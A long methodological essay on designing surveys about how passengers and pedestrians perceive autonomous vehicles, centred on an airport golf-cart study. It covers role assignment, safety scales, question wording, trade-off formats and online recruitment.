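| Being followed is uncomfortable | 7 | The cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of the way | 11 |
| A faster vehicle should be able to overtake | 7 | There is no space to do anything else | 9 |
| There is no room to move either way | 7 | It bothers no one | 6 |
| The cart might hit me | 6 | The walker may not have noticed the cart | 6 |
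| The pylons are the tighter restriction | 5 | The left side will clear eventually | 4 |
| Faster vehicles keep left | 5 | A pedestrian would do the same | 3 |
| The walker has priority | 2 | Pedestrians have right of way | 3 |

No passenger gave being late, bored or embarrassed as a reason. "Safest" may include their own safety, but several of the other reasons are about the walker. Perhaps people are that considerate, or perhaps they never pictured themselves as passengers in a hurry, since the sketch gave them no destination or deadline. Telling half the passengers that their flight boards in ten minutes would be an easy way to test this.

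Passengers thought following was the polite option, but people in the walker's place disliked having a cart behind them, so "It bothers no one" also seems to be wrong.

The same thing may explain the results for the cart behind a group of people, where it could either follow them or request a way through. Passengers rated the request as significantly more dangerous, less appropriate, less comfortable and more unexpected than following, and they trusted the cart less when it made the request. Pedestrians only found the request more unexpected. This may be because they didn't much like either behaviour, rather than because they don't mind a cart asking them to move. They felt less safe than passengers with both behaviours, and when the cart followed, they also gave lower ratings than passengers on most of the additional questions.

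Passengers and pedestrians differed less in other scenarios. When a single walker came towards the cart, passengers thought it much safer for the cart to pass on the right than to wait for the walker to clear the path, while pedestrians showed no clear preference. Before a turn, passengers rated flashing lights as safer than a path projected on the floor, and pedestrians again showed no clear preference. Passengers also felt safer than pedestrians when the cart stopped completely for a child.

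Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. A preference can be statistically significant among passengers but not among pedestrians even when the two groups answered almost alike, if one result falls just inside the usual threshold and the other just outside it. To show that the role matters, researchers have to test the difference between the groups directly.

### When the question changes with the role

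The blocked-cart result has a more basic problem, because the two groups answered different questions. Participants in the walker role chose what they would do themselves, while those in the passenger role chose between expecting other people to move and having the cart follow. Either the role or the question could therefore have produced the difference.

The groups may not disagree. A woman could step aside because she is nervous and still think the cart should have stayed behind her. If she had drawn the passenger role, she might have ticked "follow" without contradicting herself. The passengers' options also relied on the ambiguous word "expecting".

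A corrected version would tell half the participants "You are person A, walking in front of the cart" and the other half "You are riding in the cart behind person A". Everyone would then answer the same questions, with the same options:

1. What should the cart do: stay behind A, signal to A, or stop until the way is clear?
2. What should A do: move right, move left, or keep walking?
3. What do you think A would do?
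4. What do you think most people in A's place would do?

Any difference between the groups in the first two answers would then come from the role. The third answer still isn't quite comparable between the groups, because walkers would be predicting their own behaviour and passengers a stranger's, which is why the fourth is useful. Suppose both groups say that the cart should stay behind and that A would move anyway. The designer would learn that a cart programmed to stay behind people will still make them move aside, and might program it to stay a few metres back.

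The study by Izquierdo and colleagues has a milder version of the same problem. They asked pedestrians how confident they were that the car would stop and yield, but asked passengers about their confidence in the car generally. This doesn't affect comparisons within a role, such as between gentle and hard braking, but it means we can't tell whether pedestrians or passengers felt more confident.

### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

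Studies of crash dilemmas have tested the effect of roles more thoroughly than the golf-cart survey did, because every participant chooses between the same two outcomes. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, adapted pictures from the Moral Machine for seven studies. In the first, a driverless car had to kill either its passenger or a pedestrian. One group read "Imagine that you are the passenger of the car" beside a picture of the passenger, and another read the equivalent for the pedestrian, beside the pedestrian's picture. A third group imagined being an observer.

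Among the 609 people in the analysis, 22.8% of those in the pedestrian role chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 32.4% in the passenger role and 30.7% of observers. Being assigned the passenger role rather than the pedestrian role shifted answers by about ten percentage points. Even so, about two thirds of those in the passenger role chose to sacrifice themselves, and it is hard to believe that as many real passengers would.

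In the seventh study, 128 people in a Danish laboratory took all three positions, starting as observers and judging 28 dilemmas from each. The role had a larger effect here. With plenty of time to decide, participants sacrificed the pedestrians in 43% of the decisions they made as pedestrians and 58% of those they made as passengers. With five seconds, the figures were 32% and 55%. Taking every role in turn may have made the contrast between roles obvious and encouraged people to act it out. But the dilemmas were also more varied, with up to four people on each side, which may explain part of the larger effect.

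"Passenger" also covers more than one role. In another of these studies, Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the front left seat to the back. Of the participants who imagined being that passenger, 18.4% sacrificed the pedestrian when they sat in front and 44.9% when they sat in the back. The car drove itself in both cases and the picture showed no steering wheel, but people may still have held whoever sat in the usual driver's seat responsible. If the real golf cart has a seat that looks like the driver's, the survey would also need to specify where the passenger sits.

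*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) is the closest match to the golf-cart survey's method. It used plain sketches from above, with arrows for the car's two options, and randomly assigned each person a role. In four online experiments with 312 to 388 people each, participants in the pedestrian role were always the most willing to sacrifice the people in the car, and those in the passenger role the least. The gap persisted when one group greatly outnumbered the other, although people in every role moved towards saving the larger group. Most participants in the passenger role said they would give up their own life to save two or more pedestrians.

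These participants could have been trying to look noble. To test this, Mayer and colleagues put another 1,380 people in the pedestrian role and asked whether the car should kill five passengers to save them. About a third answered directly, and 41.0% said it should. The others saw the statement that it should, paired with one about their month of birth, such as "I was born in November or December", and said only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two statements, or with both or neither. This hides each person's answer, but researchers can still estimate the share *s* who want the car to save them. About 15.8% of Germans are born in those two months, so the share who answer "both or neither" should be 0.158*s* + 0.842(1 − *s*), which can be solved for *s*. The estimate was 40.1%, practically the same as when people answered directly.

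So embarrassment in front of the researchers probably doesn't explain why participants said they would sacrifice themselves. They still might not do it, because they risk nothing by giving a confidential answer about dying for five strangers, and they may sincerely overestimate their own courage.

Participants assigned the role of observer take sides too, so their answers aren't neutral. When Frank and colleagues pooled their six online studies, observers answered almost exactly like passengers, perhaps because most participants often travelled by car. In the experiments by Mayer and colleagues, observers were closer to the pedestrians when several pedestrians faced one passenger. In one of the two experiments where several passengers faced one pedestrian, observers were much closer to the passengers. Researchers who assign no role therefore shouldn't claim to have avoided the problem, because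 participants probably still imagine themselves in some role, and the researchers don't know which.

Another option is to ask people to choose without knowing which person they will be. Mayer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who had reasoned this way were more inclined to save the larger number in a later dilemma. For a cart, the question might be "You will use this terminal many times, sometimes on foot and sometimes on the cart. How should the cart behave?" This seems a sensible addition for a designer who has to choose one rule for everybody, but it can't replace the separate roles, because an average preference could hide the fact that walkers hate the rule.

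### People who already hold the role

Groups that differ in real life can disagree much more than randomly assigned ones. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the German public with academic AI experts on 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years. The abstract gives 1,110 members of the public and 119 experts, but only 1,100 members of the public remained after the researchers removed poor-quality responses. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

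One statement was that AI "independently drives automobiles". The public thought this slightly more likely than the experts did (69 against 60), but also much riskier (36 against −11) and less useful (22 against 55). Experts rated the prospect at 50 overall, while the public rated it at 4. The experts are closer to the people who build these machines, so a designer who relies on colleagues' reactions could badly misjudge what the public will accept.

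It is less clear that expertise causes the gap. More than three quarters of the experts were men, compared with about half of the public, and the experts' median age was 36.5, against 51 for the public. The experts also answered in English, while the public answered in German. Each expert saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so the expert figures for driving come from roughly 25 people.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine working on board an ambulance that drives itself, so that nobody needs to touch the wheel or pedals. The staff trusted the ambulance less, felt more anxious about it and were less willing to ride in it in emergency driving than in ordinary driving. Ten mentioned things like the unpredictability of other road users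 or the need for human judgement and experience.

Their views on blame barely changed. Although the onboard crew wasn't driving, 21 of the 34 held it most responsible for a crash in ordinary driving, while eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer and five chose the fire department. For a crash in emergency driving, the numbers were 19, nine and six. The 18 people who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the total responsibility on average.

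Yamazoe and Yamaguchi had no comparison group of people who only imagined being ambulance crew. Such people might well have blamed the manufacturer more, since they would feel no professional duty, but this is a guess. The questionnaire also left out how the crash happened and whether the crew could have intervened. Most participants had between 6 and 20 years of experience with emergency vehicles, but only one had ever used a highly automated driving service, so the others still had to imagine that part of the role.

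Hulse and colleagues also surveyed people who had encountered a real driverless vehicle. In early 2018, small driverless pods with a safety steward on board ran along a riverside path in Greenwich, London, at up to 15 km/h. Fifty-seven passengers rated the pods' risk to them at 1.65 on average and seven pedestrians rated it at 2.71, both lower than the ratings of about 3.2 in the earlier imagined roles. The lower ratings can't be attributed to experience, because these were different people judging a slow pod instead of a car, and the passengers had presumably wanted to ride. Seven pedestrians are also far too few to show that ratings differ between the roles once the vehicle is real.

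### Is imagining a role like holding it?

Psychologists argued about a version of this question in the 1960s and 1970s. Many experiments deceived their participants, and some researchers wanted a more honest method. Herbert Kelman, in *Human Use of Human Subjects* (1967), suggested telling people what the situation was meant to be and asking them to act as if it were real. Jonathan Freedman replied in *Role Playing: Psychology by Consensus* (1969) that this would only collect people's guesses about how they would behave, which can be wrong even when sincere.

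Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the usual example of the difference between what people say they would do and what people actually do. In these experiments, an experimenter orders the participant to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. Milgram described this set-up to 110 people and asked what they would do, and all of them said they would stop at some point. In the original experiment, 26 of 40 men, who did not know that the shocks were fake, continued to the highest level.

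Defenders of role-playing distinguished playing a part from predicting what one would do. In *Instead of Deception* (1972), Don Mixon had people act out Milgram's obedience experiment step by step, and many of them obeyed. On this view, the method fails when participants get only a summary and have to fill in the rest, and a sketched scenario gives them little more than a summary.

Role-playing may also be better at finding obvious effects than subtle ones. In a conformity experiment, Willis and Willis (1970) found that role-players reproduced the most obvious result but missed one in which the effect of one factor depended on another. For carts, this suggests trusting the finding that nobody wants to be hit at full speed more than the finding that passengers and pedestrians differ over flashing lights.

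People given a role may also play a stereotype. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, researchers randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and some of the guards became abusive. A few years later, Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi described the set-up to other students, and most could guess what the original researchers expected to happen. A survey participant who reads "You are a pedestrian" may likewise decide that her job is to stick up for pedestrians.

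Almost everyone has walked through a crowd and stepped aside for something, which gives the cart survey a big advantage over Milgram's laboratory. Participants who imagined themselves as walkers said they would make way for the cart, and Hulse and colleagues saw people tend to give way to the real pods in Greenwich. Far fewer people have ridden through a terminal on a cart, and hardly any on one without a driver, so the passengers' answers probably deserve less trust than the walkers'. Having passengers act out the ride first, as Pettersson's commuters did, might help.

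### Checking that participants took up the role

Golchoubian and colleagues report no check that participants had taken up their roles. The easiest check is to show participants the first sketch and ask them to click on the figure that represents them. Anyone who clicks on the wrong figure can reread the instructions before the ratings begin. Mayer and colleagues also printed a short reminder of the role under every picture. Such a reminder matters in a survey with nine scenarios and a single page of instructions at the start.

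Participants can, however, know their role without imagining themselves in it. Researchers can ask whose safety participants mostly had in mind, and whether they pictured the scene through their own eyes or from above. These questions should come at the end, after the ratings, since asking them earlier would tell people what the study is about.

It also helps to include a question that passengers and walkers should clearly answer differently, such as how much it would bother you if the cart took two minutes longer. Passengers should mind more. If they don't, participants probably haven't taken on their roles, and agreement between the two groups on other questions means very little.

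Written explanations can serve the same purpose without additional questions. Researchers can count how many people in each role write "I would feel" and how many write "pedestrians should", ideally using a coder who doesn't know each person's role. If passengers write almost entirely about pedestrians, as the golf-cart passengers often seem to have done, their role needs to be more vivid.

Dropping everyone who fails a check can bias the comparison between roles. The passenger role is probably harder to imagine, so more people will fail in that group, and those who remain may be more careful or more imaginative. The groups would then differ in more than their assigned role. It is safer to report the results with and without the people who failed, and to be suspicious of any role difference that appears only after removing them.

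None of these checks shows that the imagined role matches the real one. To test this, researchers could show the same sketches to a few dozen people who have just got off a human-driven cart at an airport. If those riders are much more in favour of the cart asking people to move than the participants who only imagined being passengers, the designer should probably go by the riders' answers.

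## Choosing the questions and answer scales

Even a participant who pictures herself perfectly as the walker may take "expect" in a different sense from the researcher. The right sense depends on how the designer will use the answer. Someone setting the cart's braking distance needs to know what walkers predict it will do, because people who are sure it will stop may step out in front of it. An operator who mostly wants to avoid complaints needs to know what walkers will put up with.

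Fairly plain wordings exist for all four senses of "expect":

- To find out what people predict: "What do you think the cart will do next?"
- To find out what they approve of: "What would be the right thing for the cart to do?"
- To find out what they prefer: "Which of these would you like best?"
- To find out what they tolerate: "Which of these would you put up with, even if you didn't like it?"

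"What should the cart do?" is shorter but a bit riskier, since people also use "should" for predictions, as in "the bus should be here by now".

### The golf-cart survey's six extra statements

When the cart was behind a group of people, participants in the golf-cart survey also marked how far they agreed with six statements about each behaviour. The statements measure quite different things:

| Statement | What it measures |
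|---|---|
| "I would not have expected this behaviour" | Prediction, although people also say this as a reproach |
| "I think this behaviour is appropriate" | Approval, in the participant's own view |
| "I feel comfortable with this behaviour of the cart" | Something between liking and tolerating |
| "I think this behaviour is dangerous" | A belief about the risk of harm |
| "I would trust a cart that shows this behaviour" | Willingness to rely on the cart in future |
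| "The cart did not seem to be aware of me" | A guess about what the cart has detected |

None of the statements directly measures tolerance. A walker who feels uncomfortable when a cart asks her to move may still accept it as part of using an airport, and the survey can't distinguish her from someone who would complain to the staff.

Three of the statements are favourable to the cart and three are unfavourable. This balance is sensible because people who tend to agree with whatever they read will end up looking neutral, but it makes the results easy to misread. Golchoubian and colleagues report that when the cart followed the group, pedestrians gave significantly lower ratings than passengers on every statement except the one about awareness. Taken literally, this means pedestrians found the cart both less comfortable and less dangerous than passengers did. Presumably the researchers had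 reversed the scores for the unfavourable statements, but they don't mention doing so.

### The Godspeed perceived-safety scale

The golf-cart survey's safety ratings came from a ready-made scale, part of the Godspeed questionnaires. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, put these together because engineers kept inventing their own questionnaires, which made results hard to compare. For perceived safety, participants rate their emotional state between three pairs of words, usually from 1 to 5:

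- anxious (1) to relaxed (5)
- agitated (1) to calm (5)
- quiescent (1) to surprised (5)

"Quiescent" means still or inactive. A high number is reassuring for the first two pairs but not for surprise, so the researcher subtracts the surprise score from 6 before averaging. Suppose a walker marks 2, 3 and 4 for a cart that swerves. The 4 becomes 2, and her average is 2.33. For a cart that stops, she marks 4, 5 and 2. The 2 becomes 4, and her average is 4.33, two points higher than for swerving. If the researcher forgot the reversal, the averages would be 3.00 and 3.67, and the difference would shrink to 0.67.

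Golchoubian and colleagues did reverse the surprise pair. They don't report whether the three answers agreed, which researchers normally check with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). It is 1 when the items are perfectly correlated and 0 when they are uncorrelated. The usual minimum is 0.7, which three items reach when *r* is about 0.44.

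Bartneck and colleagues tested the word pairs on 16 people who watched a robot arm make 12 movements at three speeds. The correlations between the pairs ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 in size, which implies an alpha of about 0.91. But the fastest movements were at the arm's maximum speed, so all three answers may have correlated because some movements were much more alarming than others. A slow cart passing on the left or the right gives people less to react to, so the correlations may be weaker there.

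Later results were often worse. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) reports an alpha of 0.37, which rose to 0.54 when the researchers reversed the surprise pair, so they dropped the scale. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) reports 0.63 after two of the pairs were reversed. If the pairs had their original layout, this makes them all point the same way only if the first two were reversed, and a high score would then mean feeling *unsafe*. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a miscoded item produced an alpha of −0.27. The researchers also judged that the scale's words fitted "perceived safety" poorly, and they left it out of their analysis.

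The surprise pair looks like the weakest. Many people don't know the word "quiescent", and it isn't obviously the opposite of "surprised". Even a pleasant surprise also lowers the safety score. In the golf-cart survey, participants rated the cart's request for a way through about 0.6 points less safe than following, and participants in both roles found the request more unexpected. For surprise alone to cause that drop, ratings on the surprise pair would have had to shift by about 1.8 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale, so surprise may well explain part of the drop but probably not all of it.

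Other critics object to how the scale was developed. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives the questionnaires 23% on an expert-reviewed checklist, although it ticks four of the 13 items, which would be 31%. The missing steps include an account of how the questionnaire items arose and a factor analysis, which tests which items belong together. For comparison, the database gives 85 out of 100 to the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, which includes a measure of discomfort. According to the checklist, Bartneck and colleagues also reported no test of validity, which seems harsh. They showed that ratings on the word pairs changed with the arm's speed much as ratings on an earlier version had, and answers to that version had tracked people's physiological reactions.

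Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, tested the Godspeed word pairs against 12 questions of their own, such as how nervous you would feel and how severely you might be injured. In one experiment, 104 people rated three robot videos on both scales and then ranked the robots by danger. In another, 124 people ranked them by safety. The new scale predicted both rankings better, though Godspeed still did better than chance and had acceptable alphas of 0.82 and 0.71. The new scale's advantage in predicting danger is unsurprising, since it has 12 questions, several of them about injury, while Godspeed has three about mood. Participants in the golf-cart survey rated 18 behaviours, which took 54 answers with Godspeed and would have taken 216 with the new scale.

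Godspeed is among the most used questionnaires in its field and exists in 19 languages, according to *Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Bartneck, 2023). Its wide use helps researchers compare studies, but doesn't show that the scale measures safety. A better defence is that Bartneck and colleagues recommended using the scores to compare versions of a robot, not as absolute values, and Golchoubian and colleagues mostly compared behaviours. A large difference, such as the one between stopping and swerving, is probably real despite the scale's faults. Smaller ones, such as passengers preferring flashing lights to a projected path, are more doubtful.

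An easy improvement is to also ask "How safe would you feel?" *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) asked people approached by a medical evacuation robot about their emotional state and then, separately, how safe they had felt, from 1 ("Unsafe") to 7 ("Overly Safe"). The top label is a mistake if 7 is meant to be the best score, since "overly" suggests that the robot was too cautious.

### A questionnaire about acceptance in general

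Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*, wanted to know whether pedestrians accept automated vehicles. They took statements from earlier questionnaires and interviews, wrote some new ones, and had about 20 experts check whether the wording was clear. In 2023, 155 German residents completed the questionnaire online before and after watching short videos of an automated car in a shared space. The researchers kept 136 respondents after removing those who had rushed or answered carelessly.

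They had planned to measure safety, comfort and well-being separately, but participants didn't separate them. People who agreed that they would feel safer around automated vehicles also agreed that walking would be more comfortable and more enjoyable, so these statements ended up together under the label "performance expectancy". The final version has five groups of statements:

| What the statements measure | Number of statements | Alpha before the videos |
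|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 10 | 0.95 |
| Social influence | 3 | 0.87 |
| Detection of pedestrians | 2 | 0.79 |
| Affinity for technology | 7 | 0.95 |
| Intention to share the road | 2 | 0.98 |

These alphas are much higher than most of Godspeed's, but a high alpha can also come from asking the same thing twice. The 0.98 comes from two statements, that the participant *intends* to share the road with automated vehicles and that she *plans* to. It is also unclear what disagreeing would mean, since a pedestrian in a city with driverless taxis shares the road with them whether or not she plans to.

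The evidence for the five groups is weaker than the word "validation" suggests. Two of three measures of how well the grouping fits the answers missed the researchers' own thresholds. The comparative fit index was 0.89, below their minimum of 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation was 0.10, above their maximum of 0.08. They had about three participants for each of the 44 statements they started with, while the HRI Scale Database's criterion is ten. They also used the same people to find the groups and to confirm them, whereas Molan and colleagues recruited a new sample for the second step. Nobody has yet checked whether people give the same answers a few weeks later, as Nordhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

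The word "expect" is ambiguous here too. Before participants watched the videos, the statement with the highest average score, 5.83 out of 7, was that they expected the vehicle to recognise them correctly. The statement came from an interview finding that people *want* vehicles to recognise them, but Nordhoff and colleagues interpret the answers as being about the vehicle's ability to do so. A pedestrian who strongly wants to be recognised but doubts it will happen could reasonably give any answer.

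This questionnaire has no questions about particular manoeuvres, so it is more useful to a cart designer as background than as a guide to how the cart should behave. It could show whether people who are generally wary of automated vehicles rate every cart behaviour low.

### Ratings, choices and limited budgets

Ratings show how strongly people feel about each behaviour, but participants can give high marks to everything. They can ask for a cart that stops for everyone and also gets its passengers to the gate on time.

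A single-choice question forces people to set priorities but doesn't show what else they would accept. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the cart on the left, and 50 of those would also accept it on the right. The other 40 want it on the right and wouldn't accept the left. On a single-choice question, the left wins 60 to 40. If people tick everything they find acceptable, the right wins 90 to 60. An operator who wants to annoy as few people as possible should choose the right, even though most people prefer the left.

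The golf-cart survey included tick-all questions about which options participants preferred. The word "preferred" is ambiguous, because some people will tick only their favourite and others will tick everything they could live with. Still, the format was useful for the one-way corridor, where some participants ticked both left and right and explained that they wanted to keep the cart apart from pedestrians or disliked having it in the middle. A single-choice question would have recorded them as favouring one side.

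When a question asks participants to tick all the options that apply, an unticked option is ambiguous, since the participant may have rejected it or skimmed past it. Asking for a yes or no on every option avoids this but takes more clicks. Tick-all answers also need different statistical tests.

Participatory value evaluation goes further in making people choose. Researchers ask participants to act as the decision-maker, with a list of priced options and too little money to buy them all. Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, used it with 1,980 Australians, who chose improvements to the designs of a minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs. Participants could afford at most about a quarter of the improvements, and they explained their choices in writing.

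The researchers first asked for a general opinion. Of the respondents, 54% supported developing autonomous systems that can detect and strike a target, and 33% opposed this. Most of the opposition was conditional: 25% of the sample opposed such systems unless they were better than humans at the job, and 8% opposed them even then.

For the submarine, participants moved sliders to buy more human control, better sensors, more batteries or more parts from Australia and its allies. 31% bought no extra human control, and 61% bought the smallest amount, which made the submarine ask permission when it was less than 99% certain. Only 7% wanted it always to ask. For the drone, they chose from seven features:

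| Feature of the drone | Share who bought it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

A statistical analysis grouped participants who made similar choices. The largest group for the drone made up 58% of the sample. Nobody in it bought human-assisted decisions, although only 30% of the group had said they didn't support such systems. A survey with only the general question would have revealed little of this.

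Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues argue that unconstrained ratings exaggerate how much people care about each value, because in the abstract every value is important. That is a good reason to give participants a budget, but the money was imaginary and the results depend on the prices. If human control had cost half as much, more people would presumably have bought it. Participants also couldn't choose to cancel the drone, so someone who opposed it completely could only help to improve it or leave it as it was.

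For a golf cart, the natural unit for trade-offs is time. Participants could get 60 seconds of delay for one trip through the terminal and choose which behaviors to use it on. Stopping completely near a child might take 10 seconds, for example, and staying behind a slow group 40. The delay for each behavior should come from a simulation or from timing real carts, since participants can't make a sensible trade-off with invented numbers.

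### Paying people to guess what others think

All these questions ask for people's own views, but a social norm also depends on what people believe others approve of. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed a way to measure these beliefs. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers then pick one action at random and pay everyone whose rating of it matches the group's most common rating. Participants therefore earn more by working out what others will say than by giving their own opinion or trying to look good.

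For the cart behind a group, participants would rate how appropriate it is to follow, signal or ask for a way through. If 70% rate asking as "somewhat inappropriate", they evidently believe in a shared standard. If the answers are spread evenly over the four points, there probably isn't one yet, which would be plausible for a machine few people have encountered. The average rating could be the same in both cases, so researchers should report the whole distribution.

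The method would be especially useful when participants are assigned different roles. Some participants who imagined being passengers thought that a cart following a walker bothers no one, while many who imagined being walkers disliked it. Researchers could pay the passengers for matching the walkers' most common answer. If the passengers still rated following as perfectly appropriate, they would have misjudged the walkers. If they matched the walkers' answer, they would have known that walkers objected and wanted the cart to follow anyway.

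Payment doesn't guarantee that people are thinking about norms, though. They may settle on whatever answer seems most obvious, such as a rule from the driving test. They are also guessing the views of other survey participants, who may differ from the people in a terminal. And if nearly everyone privately accepts being asked to move but believes others object, the paid answers will show disapproval that hardly anyone feels. Researchers should therefore also ask for participants' own opinions, without paying them to match other people's answers.

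### Reasons in people's own words

Much of the evidence that people want a cart to obey traffic rules comes from their written explanations. In the one-way corridor, participants mentioned the rule about faster vehicles 37 times and a rule to keep right seven times. No other reason for choosing the left came up more than eight times. Even if each of the 37 mentions came from a different person, fewer than a third of the participants would have cited the rule. The others may have agreed with it without writing it down, or may not have thought about traffic at all.

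People can also come up with a reason after choosing. Someone who ticks "left" on instinct and then has to explain it will easily remember a rule of the road. The rule may also matter to her only because everyone knows it. A useful follow-up would be "Would you mind if carts always kept to the right, as long as everyone knew?" People who say no want a predictable cart and don't mind which side it keeps to.

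Counts also depend on who sorts the answers. Golchoubian and colleagues don't mention a second person checking their categories. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had two researchers independently sort the explanations of the first 300 participants, compare their categories and agree on a final list, which they applied to 700. They had included video recordings of bombings as a way to hold people accountable, but learned from the explanations that participants more often wanted the recordings to settle what had happened or to improve the drone.

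The reasons participants give can even show that they answered a different question from the one asked. Danielson (2015), in *Surprising judgments about robot drivers*, describes an online survey about a computer-controlled train heading for five people. The train could switch to a side track and kill one person instead. Participants answered yes, neutral or no to switching, and had to write a reason or adopt someone else's. Only 37% said yes, compared with 90% in an earlier study of the same dilemma in which a human made the decision.

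Many participants wrote that the train should stop, which the scenario didn't allow. Some gave this as a reason for answering "neutral" and others for answering "no". Some participants blamed the people on the track. The research team at first treated such answers as protests and played down the question in several papers. Danielson later asked whether the reasons were interesting in themselves or the scenario was an unreliable way to find out what people think.

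He compared the answers with those of 73 people who had considered a human bystander at the switch. Almost half of them chose a reason that involved shouting a warning to the person on the side track, so people also try to escape the dilemma when no robot is involved. But none of them blamed the victims. When asked about a driverless car that accidentally killed a child, most participants held some human responsible, often the parents.

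Participants could see and adopt earlier participants' reasons, so a popular reason may partly reflect who wrote first. The comparison with the human bystander also came from a different survey. Still, the respondents don't seem to be at fault for talking about stopping, since real trains have brakes and it is common sense to point this out. If many participants in a cart survey write "it should just slow down", the researcher should add slowing down to the options, or explain in the scenario why the cart can't do it.

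### The order of the questions

Before the nine scenarios, participants in the golf-cart survey answered two questions about which side they prefer when passing or overtaking another person. These questions may have made them think of "keep right, overtake on the left" before they judged the carts.

Participants showed no preferred side in the first two scenarios, which had a single walker. This counts against the explanation, because a strong effect of the opening questions should have appeared there. But those scenarios used safety ratings, while the corridor scenario let participants tick a side and explain why, which makes it easier to bring up a rule. The survey can't show whether the opening questions had an effect because everyone got the passing questions first.

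Researchers could move those questions to the end for a random half of participants and compare how often each half mentions traffic rules. With 58 people in each half, they would have only about an even chance of detecting a drop from 32% to 16%, so they would need a few hundred people.

The questions at the end may have a similar problem. Participants gave their general worries only after seeing the scenarios, and children topped the list. One scenario was about a child, and it came last if participants saw the scenarios in numbered order. Asking about worries first would have avoided this, though participants might then have thought about danger throughout the survey.

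Randomising the order of the scenarios spreads such effects across them. Nordhoff and colleagues randomised the order of their statements, and Molan and colleagues the order of their videos. Bartneck and colleagues also suggest adding irrelevant word pairs, such as optimistic and pessimistic, so that participants can't easily tell what the researcher is measuring. Neither method helps if some questions always come before everything else, as the passing questions did.

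## Recruiting respondents online and checking their answers

Golchoubian and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did small tasks for money. They accepted only workers in the United States or Canada who had completed at least 50 tasks and had at least 95% of their work approved. Participants read a consent form and gave their age, gender and country. At the end of the survey they received a code, which they submitted to get paid.

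Of the 131 workers recruited, 15 failed an attention check, a question that anyone reading properly should get right, such as "choose 'strongly disagree' here". That left 116 people aged 18 to 74, including 49 women and 66 men.

Workers earned $2 for a survey that took 24 minutes on average, or $5 an hour, which is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. A worker who clicked through in eight minutes would have earned $15 an hour.

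### What the filters missed

The approval rate is weaker evidence than it sounds. A worker with 50 completed tasks could have had two rejected and still qualified, and the tasks needn't have been surveys. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the site's standard policy was to approve work automatically if the customer did nothing for 30 days, so some workers presumably built up good records partly because nobody checked their work.

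The filters also applied to accounts, so someone who bought an American account with a good record would pass both. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Leib Litman, who found the posts, concluded that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

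A single attention check catches only some careless participants. If it has five possible answers and careless participants pick one at random, a fifth of them will pass. Fifteen failures would then suggest about 19 careless participants, four of whom stayed in the data. The check also misses anyone who reads that question carefully but stops paying attention later.

Four careless people out of 116 would have little effect on the main results. Random ratings are on average the same for every behaviour, so if a tenth of participants answer at random, the measured difference between stopping and swerving shrinks by about a tenth. Random answers do more harm when researchers want to know how common a rare opinion is. CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants and sells fraud detection, cites an online survey in which 20% of young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was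 a myth. Pew Research Center put the figure at 3% using a representative sample. If careless participants agree with half of what they read, 36% of the sample would have to be careless to turn 3% into 20%. A cart survey that asked whether people would deliberately block the cart could overstate the number who would in the same way.

Nobody can repeat this recruitment exactly, because Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026.

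### Who was missing

No children took part, although children were the participants' most common worry. Nobody was over 74, though older people are presumably among the main users of carts in terminals. The survey asked about age, gender and country but not about disability, so the researchers can't tell whether anyone in the passenger role had trouble walking.

The sketches also excluded people who couldn't see them. This matters because blind walkers rely on hearing the cart, and not hearing it was participants' second most common worry. Researchers could write descriptions of each scenario for screen readers to read aloud, and recruit through organisations of blind people. They would need to test the descriptions separately, since people who hear a scenario may imagine different distances and speeds from those who see it drawn.

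Golchoubian and colleagues acknowledge that their results may hold only in the US and Canada, or in countries that drive on the right. Singapore, where Changi Airport now runs autonomous wheelchairs, drives on the left, so a machine programmed to overtake on the left might do the opposite of what people there expect.

### Other ways to find people

Most researchers who used Mechanical Turk can switch to a paid panel, a company with a register of people willing to take surveys. Panels are quick, and many let researchers set quotas for age or sex. But people who join may be unusual in ways that quotas don't correct. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compared answers from Prolific, a widely used panel, with answers from a sample matched to the US census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The two sets of answers didn't always agree. This is relevant to a cart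 survey, which measures something close to attitudes to AI.

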